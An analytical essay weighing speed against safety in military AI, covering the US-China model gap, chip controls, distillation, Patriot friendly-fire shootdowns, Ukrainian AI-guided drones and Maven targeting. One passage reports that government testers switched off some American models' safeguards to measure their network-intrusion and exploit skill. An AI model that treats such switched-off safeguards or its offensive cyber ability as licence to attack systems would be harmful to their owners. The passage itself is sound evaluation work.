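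Abou-Elias and Hartung complain that Hegseth's January strategy contains no detailed guidance on coordinating with allies. But none of these critics names an ally that has refused to connect to an American AI system, so the danger is plausible but unproven. Allies that fear China may also accept American software with few questions, because they have no better protection.

### One failure can ground a programme

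Even if soldiers are willing to keep using a machine after it malfunctions, they may not be allowed to. Konaev and colleagues note that the military has safety procedures for deciding whether a system can return to service. A single accident can therefore sideline a whole fleet, including the machines that were working well.

Suppose a drone fleet has a 2% chance each month of an accident serious enough to ground every drone for six months. On average, the fleet will fly for 50 months between groundings and be available about 89% of the time. If the monthly chance is 10%, it will fly for only ten months between groundings and be available about 63% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare fault that grounds the whole fleet can reduce capability more than a common one that affects a single drone at a time.

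An advocate of speed could reply that the grounding causes the loss, so the Pentagon should change the rule. It probably would in wartime, and commanders would keep flying. That makes sense if they understand the fault and can avoid the conditions that trigger it, but otherwise they risk losing more drones to it.

### Imperfect weapons have won wars

Soldiers have always fought with weapons that fail. Before and after the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough to destroy a target. Congress's auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite this as a warning about exaggerated claims for technology. But the coalition still drove Iraq out of Kuwait, so the example also supports the opposing argument that a military can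 win with weapons that don't work as well as promised.

Commanders can often make up for unreliable weapons by using more of them. This may not work for drones that run identical software, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. Commanders also need to know the failure rate to work out how many to send.

In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent public test data. AI has improved greatly since then, so the figures do not describe Maven today. But even a poor result was useful at the time, because it showed commanders that Maven could quickly sort large numbers of images and that an analyst should check its identifications before anyone fired.

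### When safety work costs capability

Advocates of speed reasonably complain that people use "safety" for many different things, including paperwork and political limits. Some of these make a weapon more effective, and others make it less effective.

| Kind of work | What it can add | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out where a system fails | Crews use it where it works | Time and test ranges |
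| Attacking the system before an enemy does | Fewer surprises in battle | Scarce experts, repeated for each new version |
| Using a model whose reasoning people can follow | Users notice mistakes | Often some accuracy |
| Correcting a model's bias against a group | Fairer decisions, for example on promotions | Some predictive accuracy |
| Requiring a person to approve each shot | A chance to catch errors | Seconds that a crew under attack may not have |
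| Adding equipment to monitor the system | Earlier warning of faults | New openings for spies and hackers |
| Repeating another office's security review | Very little | Months |
| Forbidding a use altogether | Perhaps public and allied support | The mission itself |

Human approval is the most disputed of these. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, favored relying on the machine over requiring human approval, according to *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026). If software outperforms people at a task, a person who must approve every action will slow it down and may overrule it when it is right. But the Pentagon can only know that the software is better by testing it against people.

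Kane and Chaudhry separate two checks that officials often treat as one. Security accreditation determines whether new software would endanger the network it runs on. Kane and Chaudhry would grant it provisionally and then monitor the software continuously. Capability evaluation determines whether the software does what its maker claims and how it fails. They insist that nobody should relax this check, and that a model should not be used in targeting unless testers have compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

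The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about forbidden uses. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A limit on autonomous weapons could reflect a judgement that the model is not yet reliable enough, which better test results could change. It could also reflect a moral objection that would remain even if the model worked perfectly. A ban on mass surveillance rests mostly on moral objections. Such limits may be right, but they reduce what the military can do, and their supporters should defend them on moral or legal grounds, not as a way to increase combat power.

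Rejecting the limits also has a downside. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An off switch makes a weapon safer when its commander controls the switch, but if a supplier or a hacker controls it, the weapon may stop working in the middle of a battle.

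Several kinds of useful safety work need not delay a weapon. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) sets out risks that the military should consider before it hands a decision to a machine. This is a first step towards turning ethical principles into engineering requirements, which engineers can work to from the start of a design. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* recommends trying autonomous weapons in less risky settings first, and warns that refusing to explore them would itself endanger American military dominance.

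Troops can also start practising before the technology arrives. Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be key to building operators' trust in the drones that will fly with them. Lewis found that militaries have done this before. Germany developed its armoured tactics using ordinary vehicles in place of tanks, and the US Marine Corps set up a helicopter squadron and began working out its tactics before it had any helicopters.

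## Who is ahead in 2026

The United States leads China in AI models and in the chips that train them, while China leads in making drones and robots. American forces also have far more experience of using AI in recent wars. So whether the United States needs to "catch up" depends on which of these advantages would matter most in a war, and on how well each military turns its technology into working weapons.

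### Frontier models

Researchers usually measure the gap between the two countries' best models in months. They take a new Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organization, does this with an index that combines many tests. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American.

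The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same two models on cyber tasks, such as breaking into software. Clark (2026) quotes its results in the newsletter *Import AI 465*.

| Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
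|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| British institute, quoted by Clark | Both models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The British institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap was closing.

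The lead is hard to express in months, though. Epoch AI also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June. Since January 2026, open models have been four months behind on average, and 8 points behind on the index. But Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The two estimates probably differ because the leading companies improve in jumps, so a rival can match the best model from four months ago and still score far below the newest one.

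Percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

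Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. If the top model is rated 1,500, a rival rated 2.7% lower is about 40 points behind, and users would prefer the top model's answer about 56% of the time. These ratings are a good measure of how models handle everyday questions, but a poor measure of how they handle the hardest tasks, on which two models that users like equally may differ widely.

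CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turning browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

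The first two tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so that companies cannot train their models on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but its estimates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's.

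The best evidence that China had caught up came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of building web pages and other user interfaces. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that it came third on an index by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

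A week later, British and American government testers published a less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to gain full control of the target software in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models succeeded in about 20. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the network had no defenders. Even so, these tests are more relevant to military power than web design is, because cyberattack is a military skill.

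### Chips and computing power

Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies partly got around the controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send American chips to a data centre abroad if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is enough for research, but very little for training a leading model. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, though training typically uses less than half of that capacity. If it used 40%, 750 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and training the largest models of 2023 probably took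 more operations than that.

The rule may already be having an effect. Sources told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might now need until early 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad. It also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a Taiwanese report on the same story (陳, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

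These forecasts rest mostly on anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies are looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot has rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. The model soon reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though popularity there depends on price as well as ability.

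Gul argues more broadly that China has dozens of companies with competitive models, while three American companies dominate the frontier. If one or two Chinese developers fail, others can replace them. But the Chinese companies have to share a limited supply of chips, which may keep any one of them from training the largest models. Smuggling adds to that supply, but smugglers try to hide how much.

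The controls also matter to the PLA directly. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents as evidence for restricting Chinese access to American computing power. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the software on a small drone may need only a cheap chip. Controls can delay the PLA's next model, but will do little to stop it from using the models it already has.

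### Copying American models

Chinese developers can save computing power through distillation. They send a stronger model many thousands of questions, collect the replies and train their own model to give similar ones. They do not need the stronger model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Elbaum cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent about $600 using this method to produce a model that followed instructions well.

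Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, and said it came from the company's own improvements to the model's design. Anthropic competes with all three companies, but other evidence suggests that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

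Nobody outside the Chinese AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling and espionage. If China gets a large share from the United States, a six-month lag shows how quickly it can follow, but not how quickly it could advance alone.

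One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that copying does matter. But copying is hard to block when there are several models to copy from. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to access.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers may see many good examples of web design but few of breaking into networks. This is only a plausible guess, because the British and American testers measured what Kimi K3 could do, not how it had learned.

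Elbaum wants the Pentagon to arrange exclusive access to important new models for a period before companies release them. A rival cannot distil a model without seeing its answers. But this access would lengthen the American lead only if the military could start using the models before their public release.

### Drones and robots

China's lead is clearest in physical machines. It dominates the world drone market, and Caixin Global, citing the Stanford index, reports that it also leads in robots. The United States was ahead in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion, and in notable models, with 50 to China's 30. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, sees China's strength more in robotics and manufacturing than in chatbots.

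The number of machines a country has does not show how intelligent they are. The Stanford index reports that robots succeed in only 12% of real-world tasks. This matters less for drones, because a cheap drone can be useful with a human pilot, or with software that does no more than hold its course when jamming cuts the radio link. Civilian production is also an imperfect guide to military strength. A factory that makes camera drones has much of the equipment and skill needed to make military ones, but it would still need warheads, secure radios and a supply of parts that would continue during a war.

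The Pentagon is trying to close this gap. In February 2026 it announced Drone Dominance, a programme to field large numbers of low-cost attack drones, according to *五角大楼承认中国有可能在科技竞赛中超越美国* (2026), an article by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). The programme's success will depend on whether American companies can build and sell cheap drones at scale, and a better language model would help with that only a little.

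### What the Pentagon says about China

The Pentagon published its latest annual report on China's military on 23 December 2025. It says that during 2024 Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but that American models still led. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* lists the military uses the Pentagon expects for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and producing tailored propaganda.

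The PLA may gain most quickly from AI in propaganda. According to the previous year's report, Chinese military researchers complained that too few staff had the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing content for foreigners. A language model can supply much of that skill, and a mistake in a fake social media post does far less harm than a mistake in a missile strike.

The report also says that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent commercial advances into its weapons, which does not mean that the PLA has succeeded in doing so.

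Much of what was new in the report had little to do with AI. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the DF-27, a missile that can attack ships at a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. This missile makes China dangerous even if its AI is mediocre. But AI could make the DF-27 more useful by helping the PLA find ships far out in the Pacific, which it must do to use the missile's full range.

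Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned more bluntly in August 2026 that China could overtake the United States in the technology race. He was speaking at an event in Washington held by the news site Breitbart. *В Пентагоне признали, что Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке* (Алешин, 2026), an article by a Russian state broadcaster, presents this as an admission by the Pentagon, but the remarks it quotes are conditional. Michael said that America's military and economic superiority would be at risk if it did not lead. He did not say that China was already ahead. He also runs programmes that need money from Congress, so he has reason to emphasize the danger.

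He had earlier said that when Chinese leaders make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down", which is a reason to expect fast progress from Beijing, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* goes further, claiming that China could put its technology industry to work for the military "tomorrow". That is hard to believe, because most PLA contracts with new civilian suppliers are small.

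### What each military has in service

The American military has put more AI into visible use than the PLA has. Its Maven targeting system has helped choose targets in the war against Iran, and well over a million people have used GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's report lists PLA investments in uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns, but spending on a system is weak evidence that troops can use it. RAND reviewed Chinese journals and found AI in logistics and training, but no concrete results from software for faster battlefield decisions.

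This comparison probably exaggerates the American lead. Congress, auditors and journalists press the Pentagon for information about Maven, and companies advertise their contracts. The PLA faces much less of this pressure, so a Chinese equivalent could be in service without outsiders knowing it exists. But China also wants to deter its rivals, as its parades of new drones through Beijing show, so it has some reason to reveal systems that work.

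The United States also has more combat data. The war with Iran gave American forces new recordings of missiles, drones and air defences, while the PLA still depends on exercises and simulations. Those recordings will help a ship's crew recognize an incoming missile, but they are much less useful for finding Chinese submarines.

American politics has made it harder to use the best American models. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now, so any contractor that had already begun replacing the software had lost time. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, which its senior officials considered important for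 finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

### From better models to better forces

A lead in models is worth little to a military that takes too long to use them. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, the US military needs *A* months to put a new model into service, and the PLA needs *C* months. The American lead in the field is then:

lead in the field = *L* + *C* − *A*

If American companies are six months ahead but the US military takes a year to field a model and the PLA takes three months, the PLA will have a model of the same quality three months earlier. If both militaries take a year, the United States keeps its six-month lead. These fielding times are invented, and nobody has published reliable figures for the PLA. Some advocates of speed assume the PLA can field models quickly because Beijing can give orders to companies. But Chinese specialists describe incompatible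 systems and inexperienced officers, which suggests that the PLA takes a long time.

The formula also assumes that weapons need the best general model. This is closest to the truth in cyber operations, where the model finds the flaw and writes the attack. America's lead in models should therefore matter most there, and officials were already testing in 2026 whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Finding a submarine, however, depends on sensors in the right place and good recordings of the sea, and a smaller program with those recordings will probably do better than a frontier model without them. In an air battle, the number of drones may matter more than the model or the data.

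| | Who is ahead | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, by months | Distillation, or a shortage of chips in China |
| Chips | United States | Better Chinese chips, smuggling and renting abroad |
| Drones and robots | China | New American factories, which take years to build |
| Combat data | United States | A war that the PLA fights or can observe closely |
| AI in military service | Probably the United States | Secret Chinese systems, or faster adoption by either side |

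Secrecy also makes model comparisons uncertain, because most rankings cover only released models. A forum commenter argued in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* that the gap between public models in spring 2026 was less than two months, but about six months if Mythos was included, which Anthropic had been using internally since February. Chinese companies and the PLA may also have unreleased models, although a shortage of chips makes them less able to train models without releasing them.

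### Which kind of catching up the figures support

US companies were still ahead of China in frontier AI at the end of 2026, though by months rather than years, so the figures do not support the claim that the United States must catch up. New restrictions on chips and distillation were more likely to lengthen that lead than to shorten it. Wanting to protect the lead is a good reason to guard models and chips, which Washington can do without fielding any weapons early.

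The case for catching up is much stronger for cheap drones, because China can probably build far more of them and the United States could not close that gap quickly once a war began. The Pentagon also has good reason to catch up with what American companies already sell, since a six-month lead in models disappears if the military takes six months longer than the PLA to use them. Model rankings don't show how much of that delay comes from safety work and how much from contracts, old networks and political quarrels.

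## What wars have shown about speed and reliability

In Iraq in 2003, a largely automatic American weapon stopped every enemy missile that threatened the areas it defended. But it also killed allied aircrew, and its operators lost permission to fire it as a result. Ukraine later gained a great deal by fielding imperfect software and correcting it constantly. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used AI to carry out attacks much faster, and the Pentagon has not yet publicly explained how a strike hit a school.

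### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower sky, which is far more crowded, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army dropped this caution in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left people too little time to control each shot.

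On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists many causes. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq might have. The battery sent a signal asking the jet to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because the jet's transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew.

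The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed if the crew had waited. The US military's inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

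Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. By then, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a shot. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's sensor found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed its pilot.

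The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Advocates of speed can fairly argue that a more cautious system might have let one through, and that a single missile can kill far more than three people.

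How unreliable Patriot was depends on what one counts. It fired at nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 18% of its targets were friendly. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so it shot down only one friendly jet for every 20,500 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare mistake can make friendly aircraft a sizeable share of a weapon's targets. Such mistakes are also hard to find in trials, because at one shootdown per 20,500 flights, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of showing none.

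### Known faults that nobody fixed

The Army did not need a longer trial to find Patriot's weaknesses, though. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites evidence that operational tests had also shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct this problem or teach its crews about it. Hawley had described the dangers of the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the technical specialists who investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened".

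According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also become less able to keep track of everything in the air after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials write the requirements first, and contractors then design, build and test the system in a fixed order. Soldiers don't try it until near the end, when changes are expensive. According to Hawley, one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Extra months of testing at the end do little good if nobody has the time or budget to act on the results.

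Patriot's worst failure in the 1991 war also came from a known fault. An Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after Patriot failed to intercept it. Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would leave the computer running that long. The soldiers might have lived if the Army had delivered the correction sooner, which is a reason to speed up safety work but not to skip it.

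After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled air defence, stopped the Army's Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot "out of the fight". By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. This is the clearest case of a weapon being removed from a war because of its own mistakes rather than enemy action. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when something unexpected occurred.

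In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) treats brittleness as a design problem that operators cannot solve, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that once a weapon is in service, the conditions for overseeing it "are largely fixed". Ding would instead involve soldiers early and keep changing the software. He found that this approach reduced risks in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the Air Force used software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. ARI's claim fits Patriot, whose basic design lasted for decades, but fits Ukraine's drones much less well.

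### AI guidance for drones in Ukraine

Most strike drones in Ukraine are small "first-person view" drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the front. The last few hundred metres of the flight are the hardest because Russian units surround valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, hills and buildings block the radio signal near the ground, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late.

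AI guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the screen and flips a switch. One program then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The drone can lock on before it comes within the jammer's range, so it can keep going after it loses the radio link. A person still chooses the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells the extra camera and computer board for about $50 to $100.

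Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gathered the best-known figures in dozens of interviews for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives results for The Fourth Law's module. DroneXL (2026) also reported the claims for Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. An older estimate in the Christian Science Monitor came from a Ukrainian official.

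| Source | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with AI guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% on average, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and manufacturers |
| DroneXL, October 2025 | 20% | 80% | Preliminary data from one brigade |
| DroneXL, January 2026 | Not given | Over 70% | A sales pamphlet |
| Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%, but 10% for some new pilots | About 80% | An official's forecast in 2024 |

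If these figures are right, guidance cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from almost seven (at a hit rate of 15%) to between one and two (at 75%). In most cases its hit rate is less than double that of the best pilots, but soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. Guidance therefore makes ordinary pilots more useful, which matters a great deal to an army with far fewer people than its enemy.

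None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and several come from people who sell the technology. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article in that magazine, contrasts developers' claims of 80% with the mixed results described by the commander of a National Guard drone unit. It also reports that jamming brings down at least half of these drones before they reach the target. Guidance for the last stretch cannot help a drone that crashes before its pilot picks a target, so the highest figures may cover only the drones that got close enough to lock on. If half of the drones launched get that close and 75% of those hit, about 38% of all launches would succeed, which is still two and a half times the usual rate.

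Individual attacks support the claim that AI guidance can hit targets that pilots cannot. A New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee drone hitting a building held by Russian soldiers after drones flown by hand had missed it. A pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that without AI guidance his unit "simply could not hit" what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

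Ukraine has also quickly expanded its use of AI in drones. Of the nearly two million drones it bought in 2024, only about 10,000 certainly had AI guidance. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described both sides' use of AI in drones as limited. By the end of that year, drones with new autonomous features were in daily combat along the front. Janes reported in September 2026 that more than 10,000 Hornets, munitions from the company that makes Bumblebee, had been used. But these systems automate particular tasks, such as following a target, rather than a whole attack. "We're not at full independent 'killer robot' level," a National Guard programmer said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

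### How Ukraine corrects its software

Ukrainian developers mostly start with free, publicly available vision models and retrain them on footage from the front. Many of the models are small and made for one type of drone or even one part of the front line. Bondar told Breaking Defense that small models are easier to train and update, and far cheaper (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025). When Russian troops start using a new kind of decoy or camouflage, developers collect pictures of it and retrain the model.

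Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles, can be updated quickly. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples of its sound, and then it updates all the stations remotely. Only 1.6% of Zvook's alerts are false alarms, according to CSIS.

This is fast, but it still includes testing. The Ukrainian defence ministry set up a common standard for labelling its footage and keeps a separate collection of images for testing. The test images show a given Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. A model that has only memorized its training pictures will do badly on them. Companies can train their software on the ministry's data, but only on the ministry's computers, so the data stay secret.

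In 2024 the American company Shield AI also tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone before combat, flying it at a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then sent the drone 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defence battery for a rocket strike. A realistic test therefore need not take months if the military knows which danger matters most.

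Another American company, Skydio, learned the same lesson but suffered more for it. It had designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Russian jammers blocked the X2's fixed radio frequencies, and the drone's reputation among Ukrainian troops suffered. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times in about two years and used what they learned to build a new model, the X10D. The company has since shipped about 1,000 drones to the country. Both sides of the argument can cite this case. An old, slow requirements process had produced a drone unfit for the war, and feedback from the front helped fix it. But Skydio lost soldiers' trust through the early failure and needed a new drone to regain it.

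The German broadcaster DW cites reports from early 2026 that, during trials in Ukraine in 2025, many HX-2 drones from the German company Helsing crashed soon after takeoff or were unfit to fly, and few hit their targets. Helsing disputed this and called the first results "encouraging". If the reports were accurate, testing at the front exposed the drones' faults within months, before an army depended on them.

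Fibre-optic cable was another fast answer to jamming, besides AI. Some drones trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that the share of such drones in the fleet of Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70%. Ukraine's advantage therefore comes partly from its willingness to try anything cheap that might work, and an army focused too narrowly on AI could have missed this option.

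### Why drones are easier to rush than air defence

The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence for fielding early. Ukraine's army could not wait for perfect software, and its soldiers found problems that testing on American ranges had not prepared them for. Fielding early worked partly because each mistake did little harm. If a drone's guidance fails, the army usually loses only that one inexpensive drone. A person has already picked the target, which is usually a vehicle or trench in an area full of soldiers. Another drone often films the result, so developers can see what went wrong and try again the next day.

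Patriot had none of these advantages. It fired only 11 times at aircraft or missiles in the 2003 war, its computer largely chose the targets, and an error could kill an ally. An army that corrected such a system only after failures in combat would learn slowly and lose lives in the process.

Speed and safety also conflict less in a drone than they might seem to, because guidance that stays on the chosen vehicle is both more reliable and more deadly. But CSIS warns that this guidance is still imprecise, and that it usually hits the tank but not always the weak spot that would destroy it. A miss of a metre or two matters far more in a street with civilians than in an empty field, so a good record at the front does not prove that the same drone is safe to use in a city.

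### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven, the targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Such a pace does not by itself show that people approved targets carelessly. If 100 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had ten targets and almost two and a half hours for each one. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war, when they had more time. But a target chosen early needs another check before the strike, because people may since have moved into a building or changed its use. At this scale, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong targets.

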